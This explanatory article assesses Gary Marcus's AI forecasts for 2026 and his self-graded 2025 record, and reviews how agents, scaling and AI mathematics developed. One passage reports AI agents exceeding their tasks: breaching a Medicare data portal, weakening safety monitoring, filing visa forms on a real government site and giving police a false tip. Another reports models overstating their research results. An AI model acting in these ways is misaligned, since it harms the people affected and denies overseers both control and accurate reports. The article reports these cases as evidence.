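# Gary Marcus's AI Predictions for 2026 and His Scorecard for 2025

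## What Marcus predicted for 2026, and why

Gary Marcus, born in 1970, is an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He is one of the best-known critics of the idea that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, will lead to human-like intelligence. In late December 2025 he published a blog post, *Six (or seven) predictions for AI 2026 from a Generative AI realist*, in which he made new predictions and claimed that nearly all of his firmest ones for 2025 had come true. Generative AI produces text, images, video or code, mostly with LLMs and related networks. "Realist" is Marcus's own label, and the podcast Keen On America remarked that some would call him a sceptic. The post was out by 22 December, when a legal technology blog published a short notice of it, *6-7 AI Predictions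 from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025).

### The argument behind the forecasts

Marcus's doubts are much older than ChatGPT. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that people think partly with rules that apply to any case, familiar or not, and that the neural networks of the day had no reliable way to learn such rules. In one demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. When he then gave it odd numbers, it tended to get the last digit wrong, because every binary number in its training had ended in 0. A person who understands the rule "copy the number" can apply it to odd numbers too.

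He thinks LLMs have the same weakness on a far larger scale. They do well on cases close to their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones, and they hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that scaling would not fix this. Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). His claim is about pure scaling, without other techniques, and in February 2025 he wrote in Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. His preferred remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. He also wants systems to predict and plan using world models, which are internal representations of how things are and how they change.

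Marcus's economic argument grew out of his technical one. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says he warned in 2023 that the AI companies were all using very similar techniques on very similar data. No company would therefore have much of a technical moat, an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, so price wars would follow and profits would be hard to find. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, with "very little moat for anyone". He quoted that forecast again the next January in Fortune (2025). Most of his seven forecasts for 2026 apply one or other of these arguments, so they are less independent of each other than they look. If scaling improved models more than Marcus expected, several could fail at once.

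The December post opens with Marcus's review of 2025. He wrote that artificial general intelligence had not arrived and that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was "underwhelming" and still hallucinated. He judged AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to be unreliable. He also wrote that scaling had reached diminishing returns, that few AI companies apart from the chipmaker Nvidia were making a profit, that OpenAI had lost much of its lead, and that neurosymbolic AI was "starting to rise". By his own count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions, the top tier of a list of 25, had proved correct.

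Some of these items are checkable facts, and others are judgements about mood, such as the remark that faith in scaling as a route to general intelligence "has dissipated". The computer scientist Cal Newport held a similar view of agents. His *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

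### The seven forecasts

**Marcus predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.** AGI is AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Marcus calls this forecast a holdover. It extends the first item on his 2025 list, which disputed Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus gives almost no argument for the forecast in the new post. He writes instead that few people would now publicly disagree, and points to the doubts of the researchers Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error.

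Sutskever and Sutton had both voiced such doubts. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, Jessica Taylor quotes Sutskever's estimate of five to twenty years until AI can learn as well as a human, and Sutton's view that LLMs will not represent the leading edge for "more than a decade". James Landay of Stanford University also predicted no AGI in 2026, in a December round-up by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. But Marcus overstated the agreement. Taylor's collection for the same year includes Musk expecting digital superintelligence by the end of 2026 "for sure", the programmer Victor Taelin giving AGI in 2026 better than even odds, and the AI company Anthropic expecting systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. Because informed people disagreed with Marcus's forecast, it is worth more than his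 presentation suggests.

Its weakness is that there is no agreed test for AGI. Taylor thinks the term is becoming less useful with time, and the definitions she quotes support her view. One forecaster, David Patterson, defines AGI as AI "capable of doing all jobs". In an earlier bet, Taelin defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step) as competently as he does. A system could easily pass Taelin's test and fail Patterson's. At New Year, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed another test, the "Turing-AGI Test", in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*.

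Marcus complained in his 2025 list that people would "play games to weaken the definition" of AGI. A sceptic could also do the opposite and raise the bar whenever a machine clears it. The best guard against that is to commit to a standard beforehand, as Marcus did with the Marcus-Brundage tasks, ten challenges from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI will do by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that ordinary people can do some of the tasks but only exceptional people can do others. The tasks are therefore a rough guide to AGI rather than a definition, since a system could fall short of a prize-winning novelist and still match most people at most things.

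Marcus's forecast would be clearly wrong if a system did nearly all the mental work people do, at a level that researchers outside the company selling it accepted as general. If no such system exists on 31 December 2026, he will be right about the first year only, because the bracketed "(or 7)" extends the forecast through 2027.

**Household robots that are "all demo and very little product".** Marcus names Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and those made by the American start-up Figure. He expects plenty of laboratory demonstrations, but thinks that getting such robots to work in people's homes will be "very very hard". He cites two damning reviews of one early prototype, by the journalist Joanna Stern and the video reviewer Marques Brownlee, and repeated warnings from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Two reviews of a single prototype are weak evidence of where the industry would be a year later.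 Brooks's warnings are better evidence because others can check his record. Since 2018 he has graded his own dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel every January, and he judges that he has been slightly too optimistic. The forecast also fits Marcus's general theory, because every home has its own clutter and layout, so a domestic robot constantly meets unfamiliar cases.

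This is among the easier of the seven predictions to check, because it depends on whether companies deliver robots to paying households. However, Marcus doesn't say how many robots would be more than "very little." He would be wrong if thousands of humanoids were doing a useful range of chores in ordinary homes without remote control, and right if there were only a few hundred early units or a long list of deposits. The prediction would be harder to judge if a robot sold in large numbers but did little, because his forecast is about product, while his reason for it is about whether the robots work.

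**No country takes a decisive lead in generative AI.** This prediction extends the moat argument to countries. If companies with similar methods and data cannot hold a lead over each other, countries should not be able to either. Marcus had already made this argument in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a nearly state-of-the-art model for what he put at roughly a fiftieth of earlier training costs. He wrote in The Spectator that the race for AI supremacy was over for now, "and the US didn't win".

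A reader commenting on Marcus's post asked whether progress in such a race should be measured by benchmark scores or by economic and strategic gains. The choice matters because two countries might have models of nearly equal quality while one of them owns most of the chips and earns most of the revenue. Marcus's reasoning is about techniques that rivals can copy, so model quality is the natural measure. On that measure, he is right if the second country's best models trail the leader's by months, and wrong if one country pulls so far ahead that its rivals have nothing comparable and no evident way to catch up. Because he ruled out only a "decisive" lead, the United States could lead all year without proving the forecast wrong.

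**Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI "will escalate".** Marcus gives no separate reason in the post, but he evidently expects researchers who lose faith in scaling to try other approaches, and he has long recommended these two. The prediction is weak because "escalate" has no threshold and he does not say whether to count papers, money, start-ups or finished products. Work on almost any approach will also grow when the whole field is growing. A stricter test would be whether these approaches gained ground relative to ordinary LLM work, with large new investments or leading systems that depend on them.

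The forecast also depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. Under a broad definition, an LLM that hands a sum to a calculator or a proof to a proof checker qualifies, because it combines a neural network with a symbolic program. The big companies were building such systems well before 2026, so the forecast could hardly fail. Far fewer systems qualify if the term covers only those with symbols at the core of their design. Marcus also predicts more work, not better results, so he would be right even if a year of heavy spending on world models produced no progress.

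Marcus predicts that people will look back on 2025 as the year of the **"peak bubble"**, when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He places the turning point in September 2025, when investors grew excited about a deal between the software company Oracle and OpenAI. Marcus (2026) recalls in *Game over, man?* that he called this excitement "peak bubble" at the time. His reason is again the lack of a moat and of profits. Worry about a bubble was common by then. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* (2025) noted that seven technology companies made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars while valued at half a trillion.

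The forecast that 2025 was the peak is the hardest in the post to pin down. Marcus writes, "Valuations may go up before they fall", so record share prices in the summer of 2026 would not count against him. "Peak" must therefore refer to enthusiasm or confidence, which have no market price, rather than to the highest share prices. He sets no deadline for the fall and doesn't make clear what has to fall. One commenter asked him to say whether he meant the whole market or only technology shares.

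Marcus's claim about timing is the one that can be checked. He would have a good case if, by the end of 2026, AI valuations were well below their highs and investors traced the loss of confidence back to autumn 2025. He would be wrong if confidence held through the year. If a crash came but its causes lay in 2026, he would have been right about the bubble but wrong about when it peaked.

**A growing backlash, with AI an issue in the midterms.** In his sixth forecast, Marcus predicts that public backlash against generative AI and "radical deregulation" will escalate, and that AI will be an issue in an American election for the first time, in the November 2026 midterms. He adds that President Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI as a result.

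The first part was a safe prediction. On 23 December Fortune (2025) also expected a growing social and political backlash in 2026, and cited a venture capitalist's complaint that people in technology did not grasp how far the country had turned against them. The midterm claim is bolder, and one of Marcus's readers thought he overrated how much voters cared. It has a fixed date and can be checked against advertisements, candidates' platforms, ballot measures and polls. The claim is correct if candidates in a number of contested races campaigned on AI or data centres, and wrong if the subject stayed with specialists and lobbyists. Marcus does not predict that the issue will decide the vote.

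The part about Trump cannot fail as worded, since "may" and "eventually" together rule out no outcome. *The (possibly) coming AI backlash and information warfare* reproduces a much firmer version that Marcus wrote for the magazine Politico, in which he predicted that by the end of 2026 Trump "will have begun to distance himself" from the pro-AI industrial policies of 2025. Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* gives his reasons at greater length. He expected Trump to take the blame for deepfakes, for delusions and suicides linked to chatbots, and for AI-driven cyberattacks, while anger grew over data centres and energy prices. He also expected big projects such as Stargate, the data-centre venture Trump had championed, to look like unprofitable mistakes.

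That version is the one to test because it has a deadline and specifies the policies at stake. However, Marcus may well have thought it improbable, since the Politico feature collects what he calls "unlikely scenarios that could nonetheless come true". If it proves wrong, that should count against him less than a wrong prediction about the midterms.

Marcus's seventh prediction, which he calls a "metaprediction", is that these forecasts will do worse than his last set. He is happy about the reason, which is that the field had gone from stagnant ("all LLMs all the time") to more fluid and open-minded. In his view, that change might lead to genuine progress. The prediction is somewhat candid, but it also partly protects his record, since every miss elsewhere on the list helps to make it true.

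The arithmetic also favours his seventh prediction, that he will score worse in 2026 than in 2025. He got 16 of 17 right in 2025, or 94 per cent. One miss among the other six new predictions would lower his score to 83 per cent, so the seventh fails only if all six succeed. It has to be scored on those six alone, because including it in its own total can produce a contradiction. If the first six succeed and the seventh fails, he scores six out of seven, or 86 per cent, which is worse than in 2025 and makes the seventh true. But he then scores seven out of seven, which is better than in 2025 and makes the seventh false. The comparison with 2025 is still loose, because the 17 were the predictions he felt surest of, and he did not rank the new ones by confidence.

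## The 2025 scorecard and the dispute over how Marcus grades himself

At the start of 2025, Marcus published 25 forecasts for the year: seventeen of high confidence, six of medium confidence and two of low confidence that he thought "worth discussing". He gave no probabilities. His score of sixteen out of seventeen covers only the high-confidence forecasts, and he does not grade them individually in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. The score alone convinced some people, including the host of Keen On America, who called his warnings "eerily accurate" and thought 2025 looked as if Marcus had scripted it.

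### The seventeen high-confidence predictions

The grades below are for 31 December 2025. A prediction counts as plainly correct only if every part of it held.

| Subject | What Marcus predicted for 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No AGI | Correct |
| | No single system solves more than four Marcus-Brundage tasks | Correct |
| | Unreliability continues | Correct |
| | Hallucinations continue | Correct |
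| | Reasoning errors continue | Correct |
| | His three predictions about OpenAI's o3 model hold | Mostly correct |
| Products | Agents get endless hype but stay unreliable, except perhaps in narrow uses | Correct |
| | No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons* | Correct |
| | OpenAI previews products months or years before wide release | Arguable |
| | Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | Arguable |
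| Money and work | AI models earn modest profits or none, while chipmakers do well | Correct |
| | AI replaces few if any radiologists | Correct |
| | AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | Correct |
| Law and resources | The US has very little consumer protection, and much of the world looks to Europe | Arguable |
| | AI safety institutes have little legal power to stop dangerous models | Correct |
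| | Copyright lawsuits continue | Correct |
| | Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | Correct |

Only three of these predictions specify a number or a clear event. The first is that AGI would not arrive in 2025, which hardly anyone disputes, even though there is no agreed test for it. The second is that AI would manage no more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks. Taylor graded this one independently and marked it "Correct". She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the ten. The third is the ceiling on job losses. Unemployment in the United States stayed below 5 per cent all year, so AI cannot have put anything like a tenth of American workers out of a job. But the ceiling was very high, and one of Marcus's readers pointed out that even 5 per cent would be a massive loss in a single year.

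Most of the other predictions were that a known problem would continue. Courts rarely resolve a docket of copyright suits within a year, and nobody had a plan to end hallucinations by December. Three of the predictions also overlap, since hallucinations and reasoning errors are two of the main ways a model can be unreliable. Marcus therefore got three points for what is close to one prediction. The evidence for it was good. Futurism reported that in OpenAI's own tests, o3 and the smaller o4-mini hallucinated more than older models.

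In the item about o3, Marcus says only that he stands by three predictions he made an hour before OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024. Goldman (2024) covered the announcement under the headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, which continued with the question of whether this was AGI. Marcus returned to his predictions the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. His discussion suggests that he had expected people to be amazed at first, to find the model less dependable once they could try it freely, and to see its best results in areas like mathematics, where a company can generate practice problems in bulk.

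People were amazed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* collected the reactions and the scores behind them, including a jump from 2 to 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a programming rating that would place o3 around 175th among human competitors. The doubts about dependability also held up fairly well. In April 2025, Marcus's *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* reported that the team behind ARC, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, could not reproduce the December score of about 75 per cent with the models OpenAI had released, and that their best stable result was 56 per cent. The claim about mathematics is harder to grade. OpenAI also reported 87.7 per cent on graduate-level science questions, which are not mathematics or coding but do have fixed answers.

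Marcus does not say which of the seventeen predictions he got wrong, and he does not appear to have named it since. Three are good candidates. He expected OpenAI to announce products well before releasing them, and o3 did take four months, but free users began getting GPT-5 on the day it was announced. Driverless cars stayed in a modest number of cities, but "mainly in the West" is doubtful, because the Chinese company Baidu was providing about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the autumn. The United States passed no general AI law, but his prediction that others would look to Europe for guidance seemed weaker by November, when the European Commission proposed delaying some of its own main AI rules.

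That makes fourteen clear hits and three arguable ones. Marcus's count is a little generous but not unreasonable. The bigger problem is that many of the questions were easy.

### How much skill the score shows

Suppose, for illustration, that each of seventeen statements had a 95 per cent chance of coming true, independently of the others. The expected number of hits would be 17 × 0.95 = 16.15, and anyone who made all seventeen would have a 79 per cent chance of getting at least sixteen right. Sixteen hits alone would therefore show very little skill. If each statement had instead been a coin toss, the expected number would be 8.5, and the chance of sixteen or more would be about one in 7,300.

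So the score means little unless we know how likely the predictions were to come true. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters answered a closely related question, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning at the end of 2027. His prediction that AI would manage no more than four tasks by the end of 2025 was presumably safer still, because AI would have two years fewer to improve.

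Another reader of Marcus's list made the same complaint by jokingly rewriting the predictions as if an AI enthusiast had made them. The forecast of no AGI in 2025 became "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!", and the ceiling on job losses became a promise that AI might replace up to 5 or even 10 per cent of the workforce. The rewritten list is consistent with nearly all the same outcomes. Many of Marcus's predictions would have come true whether the year's progress was very fast or slow.

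The reply is that some people did not consider several of these predictions safe. Marcus set his list against Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. Taylor rates that forecast "Mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. She also records that Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would reach AGI, by his narrower definition, by the same date. Newport recalls that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, claimed early in 2025 that agents were about to start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Marcus publicly disputed all of these claims and was right.

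He deserves credit for that, but these were some of the most optimistic people in the field. Taylor notes that people who make bold short-term forecasts tend to expect a lot from AI, so a collection of such forecasts will include many that were too high. A harder comparison is with people who answered numerical questions, as in the AI Digest survey that Marcus recommended to his readers. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, typical respondents resembled junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, so people could expect AI to change the world within fifteen years and still predict 2025 well.

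Numerical questions also make mistakes hard to hide. The survey organisers put the annualised revenue of leading AI companies at about $30.5 billion by the end of 2025, while one participant who later reviewed the results had guessed $17 billion. Marcus's prediction about profits was correct, but it did not measure that growth, because a company's revenue can multiply while it keeps losing money.

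### The eight predictions outside the score

Marcus left all eight of his medium- and low-confidence predictions out of his total. They are more interesting than the high-confidence ones because more of them had outcomes that were hard to predict.

His clearest miss is about valuations. He wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI was worth a little over $150 billion when he wrote, and investors valued it at $500 billion by October. Oracle's shares lost more than a third of their value between September and December, which is part of his case for a peak that autumn, but the major AI companies ended the year worth far more than they began it. The wording is so cautious that a strict judge could decline to mark the prediction wrong, but it should count as a miss because the same judge would have marked it right if prices had fallen.

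Marcus did better with his prediction that AI companies would still lack a technical moat as American and Chinese models converged. Taylor notes that V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in the last quarter of 2025, scored about as well as o3, which OpenAI had first shown roughly a year earlier. Marcus also expected some European systems to catch up, but they were still behind.

He was right that few people would **adopt o3**, though his reason was doubtful. He expected the price to put them off, which was sensible in December 2024, when the demonstration version could cost over $1,000 for a single task. But the model OpenAI released in April was much cheaper, and the company cut its price by 80 per cent in June. Few people used it even then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that before GPT-5 only 7 per cent of subscribers to the standard paid plan used a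 reasoning model on a given day.

Corporate adoption stayed tentative, as Marcus predicted, with programming the main exception. A January opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *2026* (2026), called adoption inside large firms "sluggish" but forecast that AI would rewire the economy. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, also still had trouble with physics, although the second version, released in September, was visibly better.

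Whether **neurosymbolic AI** became "much more prominent" is arguable. Marcus himself said in December that it was "starting to rise", a weaker claim. Under a broad definition he has a case, because by then leading chatbots routinely wrote and ran small programs to solve problems. The year's best-known result in AI mathematics is evidence against the claim. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that wrote proofs in a formal language for a program to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold with models that reasoned in ordinary language.

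Marcus's low-confidence prediction of a **large-scale cyberattack** in which generative AI "plays an important causal role" can reasonably be judged correct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The AI's causal role was certainly important, but it is less certain that the attack was "large-scale". The hackers got into only a small number of their targets, and the account rests mainly on Anthropic's own investigation. The agent also sometimes invented login details that did not work, which hindered the attack and fits one of Marcus's high-confidence predictions.

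His remaining prediction was that there might still be **no "GPT-5 level" model**, meaning a huge leap across the board "as judged by community consensus". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5, but many users were disappointed, and Marcus was right by the consensus at its launch. This prediction is arguable too, though, because he was measuring the leap from GPT-4, and the best models at the end of 2025 were far ahead of GPT-4 in programming and mathematics.

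The eight predictions include five hits, one miss and two arguable cases, which brings the total for all 25 to nineteen hits, one miss and five arguable cases. That is still a good record, and the full count is more informative than a score of sixteen out of seventeen.

### Habryka's critique of the 2024 list

Marcus had given himself a very high mark before. In the post that contained his 2025 list, he reviewed seven predictions he had made for 2024 and found all seven "pretty much right on the money", with "a possible asterisk" for o3. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, to critique that result. Habryka turned each prediction into its opposite, asked which of the two fitted the year better, and then gave each prediction a score between 0 and 1.

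| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **3.25 out of 7** |

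Habryka conceded that someone could argue for four, but said five would be a stretch. Marcus called the reading "incredibly uncharitable". He said he would respond to a balanced study of his predictions going back to 1998, but that this was not one.

They disagreed most about the prediction that there would be no massive advance. Habryka thought it plainly false, because 2024 was the year of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, that autumn and published o3's results in December. Marcus replied that practically everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by saying otherwise, and that Habryka had given him no credit for it. Habryka doubted that expectations had been so high, but prediction markets from the time support Marcus. In January 2024, one put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025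 at 76 per cent.

Marcus's prediction is hard to grade because its main claim is "no massive advance", and GPT-5 appears only in brackets after it. If a massive advance arrives under another name, the main claim is false but the bracketed one is true. One commenter pointed out that the grade would then depend on what OpenAI called its products. Others questioned whether reasoning models were that big an advance, and one noted that the o3 of December 2024 seemed to be a different model from the o3 released to the public in April. That weakens Habryka's use of o3, but not his use of o1, which people could already try in 2024. Half a point for the prediction seems fair.

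On corporate adoption, Habryka argued that companies were taking up AI about as fast as they had ever taken up any technology. Marcus answered that many had tried it, but "proofs of concept are not adoption", and several commenters agreed. One added that a general-purpose AI is supposed to work without a company having to rebuild everything around it, so a long struggle to make it useful counts against it. Another commenter cited surveys in which business use was growing by 38 to 78 per cent a year. But use can grow that quickly and still be rare, and in the Census Bureau's survey only around 6 per cent of American firms were using AI at the end of 2024. It is also unclear whether Marcus meant that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest amount of it would last, which nobody could have tested after a single year.

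Marcus has the stronger argument about profits. Habryka counted the chipmaker Nvidia, which by his estimate earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent combined. Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition, and an otherwise critical commenter thought the prediction had clearly never covered companies selling the hardware. But "split seven to ten ways" was too optimistic, since Marcus concedes in his own review that most of the companies had lost money.

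A smaller dispute concerned Marcus's forecast of 7-10 models at GPT-4's level. Habryka counted more than twenty, judging mainly by the computing power used to train them. Marcus said that there had been only about two when he made the forecast, and that his figure had surprised people. A commenter replied that it had surprised only the people Marcus talked to, because others had been expecting dozens since mid-2023, and that he would have won the point if he had written "7+". If Marcus gets half a point each for the massive advance and for adoption, and most of a point for profits, he scores about five out of seven.

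In the same review, Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding. He gave himself only partial credit for calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment, and said that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared. None of these were among the seven predictions he scored, so they did not affect his perfect mark.

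Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard is easier to check than Marcus's. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) colour-codes his old predictions and has separate sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed. Commenters on Habryka's critique suggested ways to make Marcus's forecasts easier to check too. One suggested attaching numbers to them or tying them to Metaculus questions, and another proposed that Marcus and someone from Habryka's circle write a joint set of predictions for mid-2026 and settle the ambiguities in advance.

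## Did scaling and agents reach the limits Marcus predicted?

Two of Marcus's forecasts for 2026, that AGI would not arrive and that work on new approaches would escalate, rest on his claim that scaling alone cannot make LLMs reliable. Unreliability is a bigger problem for agents because their errors can accumulate over many steps. An agent that got each step right 99 per cent of the time and never noticed its own errors would complete a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If Marcus is right, agents should succeed mainly where other software catches their errors, as it often does in programming, and AGI should require methods beyond scaling.

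### Agents in 2025 and 2026

The evidence from 2025 fitted this well. Sam Altman had said in January that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport found that by the end of the year there were good agents for programming but no equivalent for other kinds of work. Marcus told him that the industry was "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that LLMs would never deliver what it had promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thought the industry had overpredicted, but he spoke of the "Decade of the Agent" and expected useful agents to arrive late. A bad year for agents therefore supported his view as much as Marcus's view that useful LLM agents would never arrive.

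Some of the 2026 results favour Marcus. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a new training method. Their group, Epoch AI, compared the models' ideas with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on it, and they ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Marcus would expect both the failure on something new and the confident, false account of it. But the test was hard, because Epoch chose a human idea that had already worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably fall short of it too,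 and the test used only one method.

Tests on ordinary work give more direct evidence. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two strongest models on its capability index. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep pace. Reviewers would have less to check if they could trust the code.

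Agents also did things nobody had asked for. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. OpenAI later described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic's agents submitted visa forms on a real government website and gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. These cases support Marcus on reliability. But he expected agents that could not do their jobs, and "clumsy" is the wrong word for agents that went far beyond their jobs or broke into a government system.

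### How fast the models improved

The main evidence against Marcus is a measure called the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people would need for each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. The paper found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

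Such a model fails half of the tasks that take 27 hours, so it should not be left to work that long unsupervised. If we assume for simplicity that the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work, its horizon is nearly 9 hours at 80 per cent success and only about 23 minutes at 99 per cent. Many jobs need something like 99 per cent, so Marcus can fairly call the model unreliable. But on the same assumption, the 99 per cent horizon in March 2025 was under a minute. Errors do accumulate, as he says, but his argument gave no reason to expect the error rate to fall so quickly.

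METR also found weaknesses that fit Marcus's account. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Scaling itself is harder to judge. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses another METR report, this one on Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no strong diminishing returns, although Anthropic redacted much of the report's public version.

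That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's remark in December 2025 that scaling had reached diminishing returns, but it does not refute his older claim about pure scaling. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, credits the progress to four things: pretraining on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), more computing time for each answer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. Only the first is close to what Marcus attacked in 2022. Returns per dollar can also diminish while overall progress speeds up, if spending grows fast enough, and Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. He may well be right about pure scaling, but *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of slower progress.

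Most forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on world events, had underestimated it the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for the FrontierMath problems was 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94 per cent by September. Some forecasts were accurate. The median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

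In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted how far the time horizon would rise in 2026, and by early March her figure already looked too low. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that people can split a month-long project into pieces more easily than a day's work, so very long tasks may be less of an obstacle than they seem.

In August, Cotra (2026) reviewed ten other forecasts she had made in *Hurtling through 2026*. In each of five areas, she had named an easier task, which she gave AI an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one, which she gave 20 per cent. AI had already beaten a Pokémon game, but she had expected that, as it was one of the easier tasks. She had also decided that AI could now get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. No agent was close to organising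 a wedding for 100 guests, and she was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party. The surprises came in software and mathematics, where computers can check the work. Agents still couldn't do most of the errands that companies had promised for 2025.

### Marcus and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

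In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress in mathematics. Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was clearly wrong, and the mistake belongs on his record even though it was never on one of his yearly lists.

Two days after the proof appeared, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He argued that it was not AGI because a brilliant mathematician had to guide the AI for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. He pointed out that a field like medicine has nothing similar. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not generalise to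 much else.

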